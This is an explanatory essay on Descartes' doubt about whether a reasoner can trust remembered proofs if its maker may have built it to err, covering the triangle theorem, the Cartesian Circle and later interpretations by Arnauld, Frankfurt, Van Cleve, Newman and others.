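# Can a reasoner trust its own conclusions if its maker may have built it to err? Descartes' doubt about memory and deduction

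## What Descartes doubted, and why forgetting the proof matters

In his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) and *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), the French philosopher and mathematician René Descartes (1596–1650) looked for beliefs that no argument could shake, hoping to rebuild the rest of knowledge on them. He also raised a doubt about reasoning itself. A proof convinces a person while she follows it. Later she usually remembers the result but not the steps, and then she can ask whether the mind that found the proof so convincing gets such things right. As long as she does not know what produced that mind, she cannot rule out that it errs even about what seems most evident.

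The doubt does not depend on Descartes' theology, because every reasoner has a maker in the loose sense of whatever produced its faculties (its capacities for forming beliefs, such as memory, deduction and sight). The maker may be a god, evolution, chance or a company that trains a language model. Philosophers disagree about whether a reasoner can answer the doubt using only the faculties under suspicion, and whether it must answer it before trusting its conclusions.

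Descartes' standard example is the theorem that the three angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. A student can prove this in a few lines. She draws a triangle and, through its top corner, a line parallel to the base. The angle between that line and the triangle's left side equals the left base angle, and the angle on the other side equals the right base angle. Together with the top angle, these two fill a straight line, which makes two right angles. Replacing the two outer angles with the base angles they equal gives the theorem. Suppose she proves this on Monday, and on Friday someone asks her what a triangle's angles add up to. She gives the right answer at once. She remembers the conclusion and remembers having proved it, but none of the steps is in her mind.

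### The passage, and a clause missing from the Latin

Descartes states the doubt most compactly in section 13 of the first part of the *Principles*, quoted here from John Veitch's nineteenth-century translation in Descartes, *Philosophical Works*. He says the mind is sure of the triangle theorem as long as it attends to the premises. But when it later remembers a conclusion "without recollecting the order of its deduction" and does not know whether the author of its being gave it a nature that errs even in what appears most evident, it has good reason to distrust such conclusions, and it can have no certain knowledge until it has discovered its author.

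Jonathan Bennett's modern version, Descartes, *Principles of Philosophy* (2008), does not contain the clause about the remembered conclusion. Bennett's wording follows the Latin here. In the Latin, a mind that has stopped attending to its premises instead recalls that it does not yet know ("recordatur se nondum scire") whether its origin gave it a nature that errs.

The remembered conclusion first appears in the 1647 French translation of Descartes, where the mind "se souvient de quelque conclusion sans prendre garde à l'ordre" (remembers some conclusion without paying attention to the order of the demonstration). Veitch's English translation includes this clause, although his American publishers state in their preface to Descartes (1913) that he worked from the original Latin editions, so he most likely took it from the French. He puts one French addition in square brackets in section 12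 but omits the brackets in section 13, so the clause reads as part of the original. Bennett remarks that Descartes evidently saw and approved some of the French changes, which gives the clause decent but not certain authority.

Descartes discusses the problem of forgotten proofs at length in the Fifth Meditation. In the passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* (1997), he observes that he cannot keep his mental vision fixed on one thing, and that he often remembers an earlier judgement when he is no longer attending to the arguments for it. He then gives the example of a triangle.

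Comparing the texts does affect how much weight to put on *forgetting*. Veitch's "without recollecting" suggests that the steps are gone, but in the French text and the Fifth Meditation, doubt requires only that attention has moved elsewhere. A student who could recite the whole proof is therefore in the same position as one who has forgotten it, until she starts reciting. Forgetting is the common case and the harder one to remedy, because the student cannot recover the proof just by turning her mind to it.

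### The doubt in steps

Descartes uses *clear and distinct perception* to mean attentive insight so evident that the mind cannot help assenting while it lasts. In the *Principles* he calls a perception clear when it is "present and accessible to the attentive mind", and distinct when it is also sharply separate from every other perception. Because a clear perception must be present to the mind, a proof worked out on Monday is no longer clearly perceived once the reasoner stops attending to it.

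The other term is *scientia*, knowledge that no later reason for doubt can shake. In a 1640 letter to Regius, a professor at Utrecht, Descartes contrasts it with *persuasio*, a conviction we hold while there is still some reason that might lead us to doubt it.

1. While the student attends to the proof, she perceives its conclusion clearly and distinctly and cannot help believing it.
2. She cannot attend to the proof for ever. On Friday she has the conclusion, and the memory of having once seen clearly that it was true.
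3. She does not know what made her. For all she knows, her nature leads her into error even in what seems most evident.
4. If her nature does that, then her having seen the theorem clearly on Monday does not guarantee its truth.
5. On Friday, therefore, she has a reason to doubt the theorem and nothing before her mind that outweighs it.
6. Scientia leaves no room for any such reason.
7. She therefore lacks scientia of the theorem, and will lack it until she learns enough about her maker to remove the ignorance in premise 3.

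In premise 3, Descartes only admits ignorance; he does not claim that anyone actually gave us faulty minds. In the Third Meditation he admits that he has no cause to think there is a deceiving God, and he calls the resulting reason for doubt very slight and, so to speak, metaphysical. Such a slight reason can undermine knowledge only because premise 6 sets such a high standard for it. Someone who thinks that knowledge can survive a few far-fetched possibilities of error could accept the first five lines and still say that the student knows her theorem. Descartes himself freely grants that she has *cognitio*, his word for awareness of a truth that falls short of scientia.

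### Three questions on Friday

The student might wonder whether she really derived the theorem, because she doubts her memory or her care. Perhaps she read it somewhere, proved a different result about triangles, or skipped a step and forgot. Even if she assumes her memory is perfect, she might wonder whether the derivation was as good as it seemed. The steps felt obvious on Monday, but they would also have felt obvious to a mind that finds falsehoods obvious. Finally, she might reread the proof and, with every line in view, ask whether her present insight is in doubt too.

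Descartes mainly worries about whether his derivation was sound. In the Fifth Meditation he falls into doubt about the triangle "in spite of still remembering that I perceived it very clearly", so his memory has not failed. A complete and accurate record of his original reasoning would not help him, because it would only confirm that he found the proof convincing, which he already grants.

Descartes wavers in the Third Meditation. When he thinks about God's power, he admits that God could easily make him go wrong even in what he sees most clearly. When he turns to the things themselves, such as two and three making five, they convince him so completely that he defies anyone to deceive him about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these as moments of pessimism and optimism that follow the direction of his attention. Commentators disagree about the epistemic status of a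 belief during the optimistic moments, while he is seeing its truth clearly.

On one reading, Descartes' doubt is limited, and some truths, above all "I exist", are scientia from the start, even for a person who knows nothing of God. Defenders of this reading cite a passage about the "natural light", Descartes' phrase for the mind's power of plain insight. He writes that what this light reveals "cannot in any way be open to doubt", because no other faculty is both as trustworthy and able to show that such things are false.

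On the rival reading, the doubt has no limits. The paragraph of the Third Meditation in which Descartes mentions his own existence ends with him admitting that he can never be quite certain of anything else until he knows whether there is a God who can deceive. Edwin Curley, a historian of philosophy, points out that Descartes makes no exception there for the self and its thoughts. Defenders of this reading take the remark about the natural light to describe what happens while attention lasts, when the mind is unable to doubt.

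For the triangle, the definition of scientia favours the unbounded reading. If scientia is conviction that nothing can ever shake, then a belief that a stray thought unsettles on Friday was not scientia on Monday either, however irresistible it felt. In the French text of section 13, which is milder, the mind distrusts everything it does *not* distinctly perceive, but does not distrust its present perception. The two fit together well enough, since the student cannot doubt the proof while she looks at it, but looking at it gives her no protection against doubt on Friday. "I exist" is a harder case, because a person can hardly wonder whether she exists without thinking, and that thinking gives her the ground for the belief again, whereas she has to go back to the triangle proof to have its grounds before her.

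### Suspecting the calculator

The student assents whenever she looks at the proof, so she can doubt the theorem only indirectly, by doubting the faculty that produced it. The encyclopedia entry compares this to using a calculator that may be defective. The user has reason to doubt every result it displays, even simple sums, without having found a mistake in any of them. *Faculty doubt* likewise concerns the reasoner's equipment rather than any particular conclusion, so the evidence for one conclusion does not reduce it.

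The comparison fails in one important way, because the owner of a doubtful calculator can do the sum on paper or borrow another machine, while the student can check her reasoning only by reasoning. If her mind is at fault, the check has the same fault. She also has less evidence of a fault than the calculator's owner usually has. People suspect a calculator because they have dropped it or because it once gave a silly answer, but in premise 3 Descartes offers only the possibility of a defect.

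In section 5 of the *Principles*, Descartes tries to give reasons for taking that possibility seriously. He writes that people have made mistakes even in mathematics, accepting as certain and self-evident what seemed false to others. More importantly, we have heard that an all-powerful God created us, and we do not know whether he chose to make us creatures who always err, even in what we seem to know best. Since we sometimes err, it seems no less possible that we always do.

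Descartes argues that the doubt grows stronger if there is no such God, because the less powerful the author of our origin, the more credible it becomes that we are so imperfect as always to go wrong. His reason, given in the First Meditation, is that error is an imperfection and a weaker cause is more likely to produce imperfect work. An almighty maker could have put the error in on purpose, while a weak maker or blind chance might have been unable to keep it out. The student would therefore need a maker with both the power and the will to build a sound mind.

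A maker's weakness does not imply *constant* error. A badly built calculator tends to give some right answers and some wrong ones, and being wrong every time would take design or remarkable luck. A weak maker only makes some flaw more likely. But Descartes' argument needs only the possibility of a flaw that affects even the most evident things, and a weak maker does nothing to rule that out.

The same consideration shows that the argument depends little on the evil demon, the supremely powerful and cunning deceiver Descartes imagines in the First Meditation. Pierre Gassendi, one of his earliest critics, thought the demon unnecessary and said it would have been enough to mention the darkness of the human mind or the weakness of our nature. Gassendi was right about the logic, since either would be enough for premise 3. Descartes replied that a brief statement does not remove errors absorbed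 since infancy, so he wanted the demon for its effect on the reader.

### The atheist geometer

The Second Objections, a set of criticisms published with the *Meditations*, argue that an atheist can be clearly aware that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles, so it seems that he can know geometry without knowing anything about God. Descartes grants that the atheist has this awareness (*cognitio*) but denies that it is *scientia*, because no awareness that someone can render doubtful deserves that name. The atheist cannot be certain that he is not deceived about things that seem very evident to him, so his theorem is open to doubt even if he never considers that possibility.

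The atheist can prove the theorem as well as a believer who has satisfied himself, by Descartes' standards, that a truthful God made him. They draw the same triangle and the same parallel, and follow the same steps to the same true result. Neither can doubt that result while the proof is in front of him. If someone later asks how they know that their minds were not at fault, the believer can answer that a truthful God made him, but the atheist can only go back to his proof. Since both men proved the theorem properly, scientia must also require some assurance that the mathematician's mind is reliable.

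Klein argues more widely in *Descartes's Critique of the Atheist Geometer* (2000) that the close of the Fifth Meditation makes the "certitude and truth" of all scientia, including geometry, depend on God. Descartes could therefore have known nothing else perfectly before he knew God. He thought he could secure this certainty by proving that a truthful God made him, but critics have called the proof circular.

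Descartes faults the atheist for lacking an answer to premise 3, not for incompetence. His complaint would apply equally to anyone else who lacks one, including a believer who had never thought about the matter or who believed only out of habit.

### Rehearsing the chain

Years before the *Meditations*, in the unfinished *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, Descartes noticed that long proofs depend on memory, and he proposed a remedy. He accepts two ways of gaining knowledge there, intuition and deduction. Intuition is a conception that an attentive mind forms so easily and distinctly that no room for doubt remains, such as that a triangle has just three sides. Deduction draws a necessary conclusion from things already known with certainty. Because it takes time, he describes it as "borrowing its certainty from memory". He compares it to a long chain. Nobody can see all the links at a glance,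 but a person who has gone along the chain and remembers that each link joins the next knows that the last is connected to the first.

Because memory is weak, Descartes recommends rehearsing a deduction. Suppose someone has worked out separately how a magnitude A relates to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E. She does not yet see how A relates to E, and cannot work it out unless she remembers all four relations. Descartes advises her to run through them repeatedly without a break, grasping each one as she passes to the next, until she gets from first to last so quickly that she leaves almost nothing to memory and seems to see the whole at once. He insists that she go through every step in order because people in a hurry skip steps, and missing even one destroys the certainty of the conclusion.

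Rehearsal works well for the triangle proof. After a few passes, the student sees the parallel line, the two pairs of equal angles and the straight line almost as one picture. If she was wondering whether she really derived the theorem, she now knows she has, because she has just done it again. If Monday's version had a gap, she has had several chances to notice it. Rehearsal is good at catching random slips because they seldom happen in the same place every time.

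Rechecking the proof does much less for the worry that the derivation was never as good as it seemed, because every pass uses the same mind. Suppose the reasoner's maker gave her a *planted fault*, an error that recurs whenever she rechecks the same question. Each pass will go as smoothly as the last, and she will feel more certain as the proof gets easier. The *Rules* contain no defence against this, because Descartes there takes the soundness of intuition for granted. He even remarks that deduction cannot go wrong when a human being performs it, which is very nearly the claim he later puts in doubt.

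Rehearsing the proof cannot protect present insight from suspicion either. It gives the student more present insight, but once she turns to other work, she is soon left with only a remembered conclusion again. A working geometer builds new proofs on hundreds of remembered conclusions, and she could not keep rehearsing all their proofs even if she did nothing else.

### Where Descartes lets the doubt stop

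In section 3 of the *Principles*, Descartes confines the doubt to the contemplation of truth and keeps it out of practical life. In ordinary affairs, the chance to act would usually pass before we had resolved our doubts, so we often have to act on what is merely probable, and sometimes have to choose between two courses that look equally probable. The French edition adds that once we have chosen, we should keep to our choice as steadily as if we had judged it quite certain. Elsewhere he says that people would rightly think a man insane if he starved because he refused all food, uncertain whether it was free of poison.

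The American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce later complained that doubt of this kind is a pretence. He wrote that a person who comes to doubt what she used to believe does so because she has a positive reason, and that philosophers should not act out doubts they do not feel. Descartes concedes much of this, saying that no sane person has ever seriously doubted that there is a world or that people have bodies. He also agrees that doubt requires a reason, but believes he has given one.

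Peirce and Descartes still disagree about whether ignorance about one's maker is a reason to doubt. Peirce would want some sign that the student's mind is faulty, and premise 3 contains none. For Descartes, her ignorance is enough to deny that what she remembers on Friday is scientia, but far from enough to stop her using the theorem to build a roof.

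## Descartes' answer, a maker who does not deceive

Descartes tries to answer the doubt by finding out who made him. In the Third Meditation he argues that a perfect God exists and created him, and in the Fourth that such a God would not have given him a mind that errs when he uses it correctly. If both arguments work, the student can trust her triangle theorem on Friday without going back to the proof, because she knows that whatever she sees clearly is true and she remembers seeing the theorem clearly. But she has to trust her clearest reasoning to follow the two arguments, as Descartes' first critics noticed.

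### From an idea of God to a truthful maker

In the Third Meditation's proof, Descartes finds in his mind the idea of an infinite being and asks where it could have come from. He relies on a causal principle, which Smith (2005), in *Clear and Distinct Perception in Descartes's Philosophy*, explains with two terms. The *formal reality* of a thing is the level of reality it has by actually existing, and the *objective reality* of an idea is the level of reality it represents. According to the principle, an idea's cause must have at least as much formal reality as the idea has objective reality. An idea need not come from the thing it represents. Someone who has never seen a unicorn can form the idea of one from horses and horns, because a horse has as much reality as a unicorn would. But nothing finite has enough reality to cause the idea of an infinite being, so an infinite being must exist.

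Descartes then argues that a mind with this idea in it must come from God, which rules out a demon, fate or chance as its maker. He adds that God cannot be a deceiver, because "all fraud and deception depend on some defect" and a perfect being has none. God therefore has both the power and the will to build a sound mind, which is what the student needed in a maker.

### Why a truthful God allows mistakes

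Descartes himself raises a difficulty for the appeal to a truthful God in the First Meditation. If God's goodness would stop him from creating someone who always errs, it should also stop him from creating someone who sometimes errs, yet everyone does. An atheist can argue from this, much as one might argue from suffering, that no perfect God made us, because a perfect God would not permit error. Descartes therefore needs to explain why a good God could allow ordinary mistakes but not mistakes about what we see most clearly.

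In the Fourth Meditation, Descartes divides judgement between two faculties. The intellect presents something that may be true, and the will affirms it, denies it or holds back. The intellect's understanding is limited, and error comes from using the will to judge things the intellect does not understand. Suppose the student glances at a ladder and declares it four metres long when it is three and a half. She did not clearly perceive its length and could have declined to judge, so she has misused a good faculty and cannot blame her maker.

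She has no such choice about the triangle, because she cannot help assenting while she follows the proof. If the theorem were false, the nature God gave her would have forced her into error, and God would be at fault. Since a perfect God is never at fault, the theorem is true, and so is everything else that anyone perceives clearly and distinctly. This last claim is Descartes' *truth rule*. He first proposes it early in the Third Meditation, because clear and distinct perception was all that made him certain he was a thinking thing. But there he writes only that he now *seems* able to lay it down.

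*Doubt, certainty, and the Cartesian Circle* (Welch, 1983) quotes a further reason from Descartes' reply to the Second Objections. If our clearest judgements were false, no clearer judgement or other natural faculty could correct them. A wrong guess about a ladder gives us less reason to complain about our maker, because he also gave us the means to measure it.

The French philosopher Pierre Bayle complained that arguments from God's truthfulness prove too much. In a passage from his *Historical and Critical Dictionary* (1702), reprinted in *Criticisms of Descartes*, he observes that nearly everyone has always firmly believed that bodies are coloured, which he takes to be an error. If God permits that error, Bayle asks, what prevents him from deceiving us about whether bodies exist? This is a serious objection to Descartes' later proof of the material world, which relies on our strong inclination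 to believe in bodies. It is a weaker objection to the truth rule, because Descartes can say that people were free to suspend judgement about colours.

That defence depends on the claim that we *cannot* suspend judgement about what we clearly perceive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the historian of philosophy Michael Della Rocca reads a letter of 1645 as suggesting that we can. If he is right, the student could have avoided an error about the triangle too, and God would not be to blame for it.

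Della Rocca also thinks the Fourth Meditation contains a circle of its own. Descartes assumes that we ought to assent only to clear and distinct ideas. The obvious reason is that only these are guaranteed to be true, but he is still trying to prove that. Lex Newman, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, replies that Descartes has another reason: in the First Meditation he resolved to withhold assent from anything he could doubt, and clear perceptions are the only ones he cannot doubt while he has them. This explains why Descartes follows the policy. It is less clear that someone who ignores it *misuses* her will, as she must if God is to be excused for her errors.

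### Arnauld's charge

*The Fourth Meditation and Cartesian Circles* calls Della Rocca's circle internal, because the conclusion is itself one of the premises. The more famous charge concerns an external circle, in which the premises differ from the conclusion but nobody could justifiably believe them without already believing it. The French theologian Antoine Arnauld made this charge in the Fourth Objections, which Jonathan Bennett translates in *Objections III and IV, and Replies*. It has three steps:

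1. We are sure that whatever we clearly and distinctly perceive is true only because we are sure that God exists.
2. We are sure that God exists only because we clearly and distinctly perceive that he does.
3. So before we can be sure that God exists, we must be able to be sure of the truth rule.

The third line follows from the second only if nobody can be sure of a particular thing she clearly perceives until she is sure of the general rule. Most defences of Descartes deny this assumption. Newman reports that scholars widely agree that the texts do not show Descartes accepting the premises of his proof *because* he already accepts the rule. Thomas Lennon, one of those scholars, adds that it would be astonishing if such a central argument were obviously circular. Reputation is poor evidence, though, and one of the proofs gives some support to Arnauld's objection. In the Fifth Meditation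 Descartes argues that whatever he clearly perceives to belong to a thing really does belong to it, that he clearly perceives existence to belong to a supremely perfect being, and that God therefore exists. Smith notes that the truth rule is an explicit premise of this proof.

Descartes answers Arnauld by distinguishing between perceiving something clearly and remembering that we did. At first we are sure that God exists because we are attending to the arguments. Afterwards, remembering that we perceived this clearly is enough, but only if we know that God exists and is not a deceiver. This condition is puzzling because someone who no longer attends to the arguments can know that God exists only through her memory of having proved it, yet that memory is enough only if she already knows that God exists.

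### Does God vouch only for memory?

The simplest reading of the reply is that present insight never needed a guarantee. A. K. Stout in 1929 and Willis Doney in 1955 both argued that God guarantees only our memory of what we once perceived clearly. The student proves God's existence by insight alone and then relies on God to guarantee her memory, so her reasoning is not circular.

Doney drew on the First Meditation as well as the reply to Arnauld. There Descartes wonders whether he goes wrong when he adds two and three or counts the sides of a square. As Welch reports, Doney pointed out that adding and counting take time, so a lapse of memory can spoil them even if each act of insight is perfect. Doney also thought that mistakes in reasoning differ from mistakes of the senses. A dreamer has no way to tell that he is dreaming, so any sense experience may mislead him, but a person who reasons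 badly could have noticed that he was relying partly on memory instead of seeing the whole demonstration clearly. Past mistakes in reasoning therefore give no grounds for suspecting reasoning done with full attention.

The proof of God must then be short enough to grasp without relying on memory, or it will need the guarantee it is meant to provide. Stout thought it was short enough without the preliminary material that fills most of the Third Meditation. In his view, holding the earlier steps in mind while grasping a whole proof needs no guarantee, but recalling a result reached earlier does.

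The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked this view in *Memory and the Cartesian Circle* (1962), which Welch quotes at length. His main evidence is Descartes' reply to the Second Objections. Descartes asks there whether we can stay certain of conclusions when we only remember having deduced them from evident principles. He adds that we must assume this memory in order to call them conclusions at all. Descartes takes it for granted that the memory is accurate and asks whether it is enough for certainty.

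Two other texts also suggest that Descartes did not think God guarantees memory. Frans Burman, a young Dutchman who questioned Descartes about his works in 1648, suggested that memory might deceive someone even after he had proved that a truthful God exists. Descartes replied that each person must judge from experience whether he has a good memory, and should take notes if he doubts it. He would hardly have recommended notes if he believed he had a divine guarantee for memory. In section 44 of the *Principles*, well after proving God's existence, Descartes still warns that memory often deceives us into thinking we have established something satisfactorily. Welch adds that if memory were guaranteed, even the vaguest impression of having once proved something would be infallible.

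Frankfurt distinguishes two of the student's questions on Friday: whether she really did see the theorem clearly on Monday, and whether what she saw clearly is true. Assurance on the first would validate her *recall*, and assurance on the second would validate *what she recalls*. Frankfurt was right that Descartes wants assurance about what he recalls, as the triangle passage showed, but this reading brings back Arnauld's objection. If God has to vouch for Monday's insight itself, the student needs some reason to rely on the insight by which she proved God's existence.

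According to Heller's *Painted Mules and the Cartesian Circle* (1996), Doney later came to argue that the proof of God shifts the burden of proof to the sceptic. A sceptic who says that a deceiver may have made the student must now give a reason for thinking this possible, and his only reason is the claim he needs to prove. Heller agrees in outline but objects that Doney's account does not rule out gaining the same true and certain knowledge by arguing against the demon from arithmetic. The student could then dismiss the demon just by pointing out that two and three make five, without learning anything about her maker, whereas Descartes thought that only knowledge of her maker could remove the doubt.

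### Why would the causal principle escape?

On the reading that limits the doubt, the doubt never applied to the premises of the proof that God exists, because the causal principle is among the truths that the natural light reveals. The student can know those premises perfectly before she knows anything about God. She then uses her knowledge of God to extend that certainty to everything else she clearly perceives, including her theorem.

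George Nakhnikian defended a version of this in 1967, which Welch also discusses. He found two doctrines in Descartes and thought that only one led to a circle. Descartes sometimes writes as if nobody really knows any clear and distinct truth without knowing God, which Nakhnikian called an aberrant view. Descartes' considered doctrine exempts some truths, such as "If I am deceived at all, then I exist", which no demon could make false. On this doctrine, someone who starts from the exempt truths can prove God's existence and then deduce the general rule.

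The difficulty is explaining why some truths should be exempt from the doubt. Descartes includes "two and three make five" among the things a powerful God could make him get wrong. If his mind might be defective about that, it is unclear why it would be reliable about levels of reality and the causes of ideas. As Newman notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubt about one's faculties applies regardless of which proposition one is considering. Most people would also find the sum much more evident than the causal principle.

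A defender of Descartes can exempt "I exist" from the doubt, since a deceiver needs someone to deceive. She might also exempt the belief that something produced me, since to suppose that a bad maker produced my mind is already to suppose that my mind has a cause. But Descartes needs the much stronger principle that a cause must have as much reality as its effect represents, and a person can worry about a bad maker without believing this principle. The truths that have a good claim to exemption seem too few to prove that God exists.

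Merrill Ring proposed in 1973 that Descartes never doubted reason, only beliefs that depend on the senses. Peter Schouls replied by citing section 30 of the *Principles*. There Descartes infers from God's truthfulness that everything we clearly perceive is true, and says that this frees us from the earlier doubts. Descartes would not have needed this inference if he had never doubted reason.

### Being certain of each and being certain of all

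Even if the doubt applies to everything, Descartes can avoid Arnauld's circle. The student accepts each premise of the proof of God because she cannot help accepting it while she attends to it. She does not rely on the truth rule, which she may never have considered. She reaches that rule only as the conclusion.

This defence depends on a distinction that many philosophers now associate with Van Cleve (1979), in *Foundationalism, epistemic principles, and the cartesian circle*. A person can be certain of each thing she clearly perceives, whenever she perceives it, without being certain of the general rule that everything she clearly perceives is true. A child, for example, can be certain of every sum she works out without having any opinion about whether her sums are always right. Doney had already explained why the general rule would need a proof. To see that one idea is true, a person needs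 only that idea before her mind, but she could never have all her clear ideas before her at once. She therefore has to reach the rule by argument, and Descartes' argument relies on God. The proof uses her certainty about particular things to produce certainty about the rule, so Arnauld's third line does not follow.

This removes the circle from the argument, but it may not satisfy someone who already suspects her own mind. The faculty doubt gives her a reason to distrust each of her clear perceptions, and she sets that reason aside during the proof only because she cannot keep it in mind. Van Cleve says the general form of the circle is the *problem of the criterion*, which he thinks any theory of knowledge must face. We need some truths to test which sources of belief are trustworthy, but we need trustworthy sources to identify those truths. The epistemologist Ernest Sosa later defended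 this kind of circular support.

### A momentary triumph

Suppose the student accepts all this. On Monday she proves that a truthful God made her, derives the truth rule, and then proves the triangle theorem. On Friday she remembers all three results but none of the proofs. She wants to use the truth rule to defend the theorem, but the rule is now a remembered conclusion too. If her nature leads her into error even in what seems most evident, it may have misled her when she proved the rule. She can go through the proof of God again, but it will reassure her only until she turns to something else.

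Newman quotes the historian of philosophy Michael Ayers, who asks, "What is the value of such a momentary triumph over scepticism?" Newman compares the thinker to Sisyphus, whose boulder rolls back down whenever he gets it near the top. This is the main difficulty for anyone who thinks the doubt has no limits, because if the doubt can unsettle any clear perception once attention lapses, it can also unsettle the argument against it.

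Heller replies that the student need not eliminate the demon again each time. She only has to know that she has eliminated him, and she knows this by remembering that she clearly perceived it. This seems a reasonable account of what she knows if she did succeed on Monday. But on Friday she wants to know whether she succeeded, and she has only her memory of how clear everything seemed.

Louis Loeb avoids the problem by attributing a more modest aim to Descartes. He takes the certainty that clear perception produces to be purely psychological, and Bennett finds the same view in one strand of Descartes' writings. *The Fourth Meditation and Cartesian Circles* calls this approach "certainty, not truth". On this reading, clear perceptions make us certain while we have them, and Descartes only wants to extend that certainty. This fits his complaint about instability in the Fifth Meditation, where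 he says that without God he would have only "shifting and changeable opinions". It also answers Arnauld's objection, since an argument can settle a person's mind whether or not she was entitled to its premises.

Heller objects that Descartes clearly means this certainty to bear on whether we have knowledge. The view also faces a practical difficulty: if all that matters is whether the student's opinions remain stable, the memory of the proof must actually stop the doubt from returning, and it may do so for some people and not for others. Someone who had never heard of the doubt would be more settled than either group, and would hardly need God for that. Yet Descartes denies scientia to the atheist geometer even if the doubt never occurs to him.

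### Seeing God without a proof

Newman and Alan Nelson proposed a different answer to Ayers in 1999. They accept that no demonstration could end the doubt for good, because a person can always think of its conclusion without its premises. They conclude that Descartes must think the student can eventually do without the demonstration. By meditating on God repeatedly, she comes to see directly what she first had to infer, until God's existence is as self-evident to her as her own. If she then tries to suppose that a deceiver made her, she fails at once, just as she does when she tries to doubt her own existence.

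The proposal that God's existence can become self-evident has good textual support. In the Fifth Meditation, Descartes remarks that Pythagoras' theorem is not obvious at first, but that once someone has seen it, he believes it as strongly as simpler truths about triangles. Descartes then asks what could be more self-evident than that the supreme being exists. In the reply to the Second Objections, he tells readers to spend a lot of time contemplating God's nature, and promises that God's existence will become as self-evident to them as the fact that two is even. The proposal also explains why Descartes, who has his argument for the truth rule by the end of the Fourth Meditation, does not claim to have overcome the doubt until the end of the Fifth, after the passage about God's self-evidence. This delay puzzles other interpreters.

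This is probably the best available account of what Descartes intended, because it is the only one on which the student has something on Friday that the doubt does not affect. But it requires her to see a great deal in a single act: that God exists, that he is no deceiver, and that her own mind depends on him. The passages best support the first of these, but very few people, including believers, would say that God's existence is as plain to them as the fact that two is even.

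The method also resembles the rehearsal that Descartes recommended in the *Rules*, and neither protects against a fault that a maker built into the reasoner. Newman and Nelson might answer that by then the student cannot even conceive of such a fault. But that would only show what she can conceive, and someone watching her could still wonder whether she was right.

### Absolute falsity and the pill

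Descartes considers this outside observer in his reply to the Second Objections. Someone may suggest that what we find completely evident "may appear false to God or an angel", and so be false absolutely speaking. He asks why this "absolute falsity" should bother us, since we neither believe in it nor have the smallest suspicion of it. If a conviction is so firm that we can never have any reason to doubt it, he says, we have everything we could reasonably want. The student may feel that he has answered a different question, since she wanted to know whether her theorem was *true*.

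Frankfurt at one time thought that Descartes was concerned only with whether our beliefs are consistent with one another. He did not yet hold this view in 1965. Nelson (1964), in *In Defence of Descartes*, had attacked him for holding that Descartes did not try to justify present clear perceptions. (This was John O. Nelson, not Newman's co-author.) Frankfurt (1965), in *A reply to Mr. Nelson*, answered that he believed Descartes did try to show that clarity and distinctness guarantee truth. But in a book of 1970 he argued that Descartes was concerned only with consistency. A sceptic uses reason to argue that reason is unreliable. According to Frankfurt, Descartes shows that reason, properly used, does not support this conclusion. It leads to the belief that a benign God made us, and so gives us no good grounds for mistrusting it. The important point for Frankfurt is that reason leads to this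 belief, whether or not the belief corresponds to anything.

By 1978 Frankfurt had withdrawn the claim about truth. He admitted that he had no textual evidence for it and that Descartes always explains truth as correspondence with reality. Descartes told his friend Marin Mersenne in 1639 that truth in the strict sense is "the conformity of thought with its object". The doubt about one's maker would also make little sense if truth were not correspondence, since it supposes that a mind could be perfectly consistent and still wrong about everything outside itself.

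In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Newman suggests a reading of the passage in which Descartes still cares about truth. He thinks Descartes wanted the knower to be able to check every condition for knowledge herself. A condition that only God or an angel could check would be no use to her. On this reading, Descartes therefore sets the standard of justification as high as he can and does not separately require that the belief be true.

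Lennon objects that if perfect knowledge is just unshakable conviction, a pill that made the student incapable of doubt would give it to her, whatever she believed. Descartes would not be satisfied with the pill, because he wants truth as well as certainty.

Newman replies that a pill that only kept reasons for doubt out of a person's mind would leave her like the atheist geometer who has never thought of the demon, and she would still lack knowledge. Descartes' certainty comes from *seeing* that a denial involves a contradiction, so it results from understanding. Newman suggests that Descartes might well recommend a pill that could produce this understanding along with the conviction.

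This answers Lennon only if the student can tell understanding from a perfect imitation of it. A pill that made falsehoods seem completely clear would give her both the conviction and the impression of seeing why they must be true, which is what she feared her maker might have done. Descartes can dismiss the possibility for someone who finds a deceiving God inconceivable, but for everyone else the "absolute falsity" is the original doubt again, and still a reason to be bothered.

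### What is left without God

Bernard Williams, who published a book on Descartes in 1978, thought the proofs of God were invalid and failed to convince even when one is supposedly seeing their truth. He also thought critics had looked for the fault in the wrong place, and *What is the Cartesian Circle?* (D'Amato, 2012) quotes his verdict that the system is structurally sound. A reader who agrees with Williams loses the guarantee of a maker who does not deceive. By Descartes' own reasoning she is then worse off than before, because he thinks a less powerful maker is more likely to have produced a defective mind.

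A reasoner who suspects her maker built her to err can still use some of the Fourth Meditation. Many errors come from judging beyond what one understands, and she can avoid those by withholding judgment, whoever made her. Withholding judgment does not protect her from errors she could not have avoided, and Descartes' only assurance against those was God's goodness.

Williams also describes the truth rule without mentioning God. He takes Descartes to be looking for an *acceptance rule*, a policy for deciding what to believe. The policy is to accept whatever one has at any time clearly and distinctly perceived. This covers remembered conclusions, so the student does not need to repeat her proofs. She also does not have to justify the policy before using it. D’Amato compares someone who demanded such a justification to a lost tourist who needs a map to get to the map-seller. Descartes thought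 God's goodness made the policy infallible. Without God, she could still adopt it because it leads to fewer mistakes than any alternative she knows of, but she would have to expect some of the conclusions she accepts to be false, and she would be giving up scientia.

Part of Frankfurt's account of the strategy also holds up despite his retraction. A reasoner can still ask whether her best reasoning, applied to her own origins, gives her grounds to mistrust it. Descartes believed that this inquiry led to a perfect maker, but an unbeliever has no such assurance about where it will lead. She might conclude that whatever made her had some tendency to produce sound minds, which would give her a modest reason for confidence, though she would have reached it by using the mind in question. But if she concluded that whatever made her operated without regard to whether her beliefs were true, her own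 reasoning would give her a positive ground for doubt, which Descartes never claimed to have.

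## The view that memory keeps the support a proof gave

Many philosophers reject Descartes' view that a reasoner needs a guarantee from her maker before she can rely on what she remembers having proved. They think a proof supports its conclusion, and memory preserves that support along with the belief. On this view, if she proved a theorem on Monday, she can rely on it on Friday because of Monday's proof, even if she has forgotten the proof itself.

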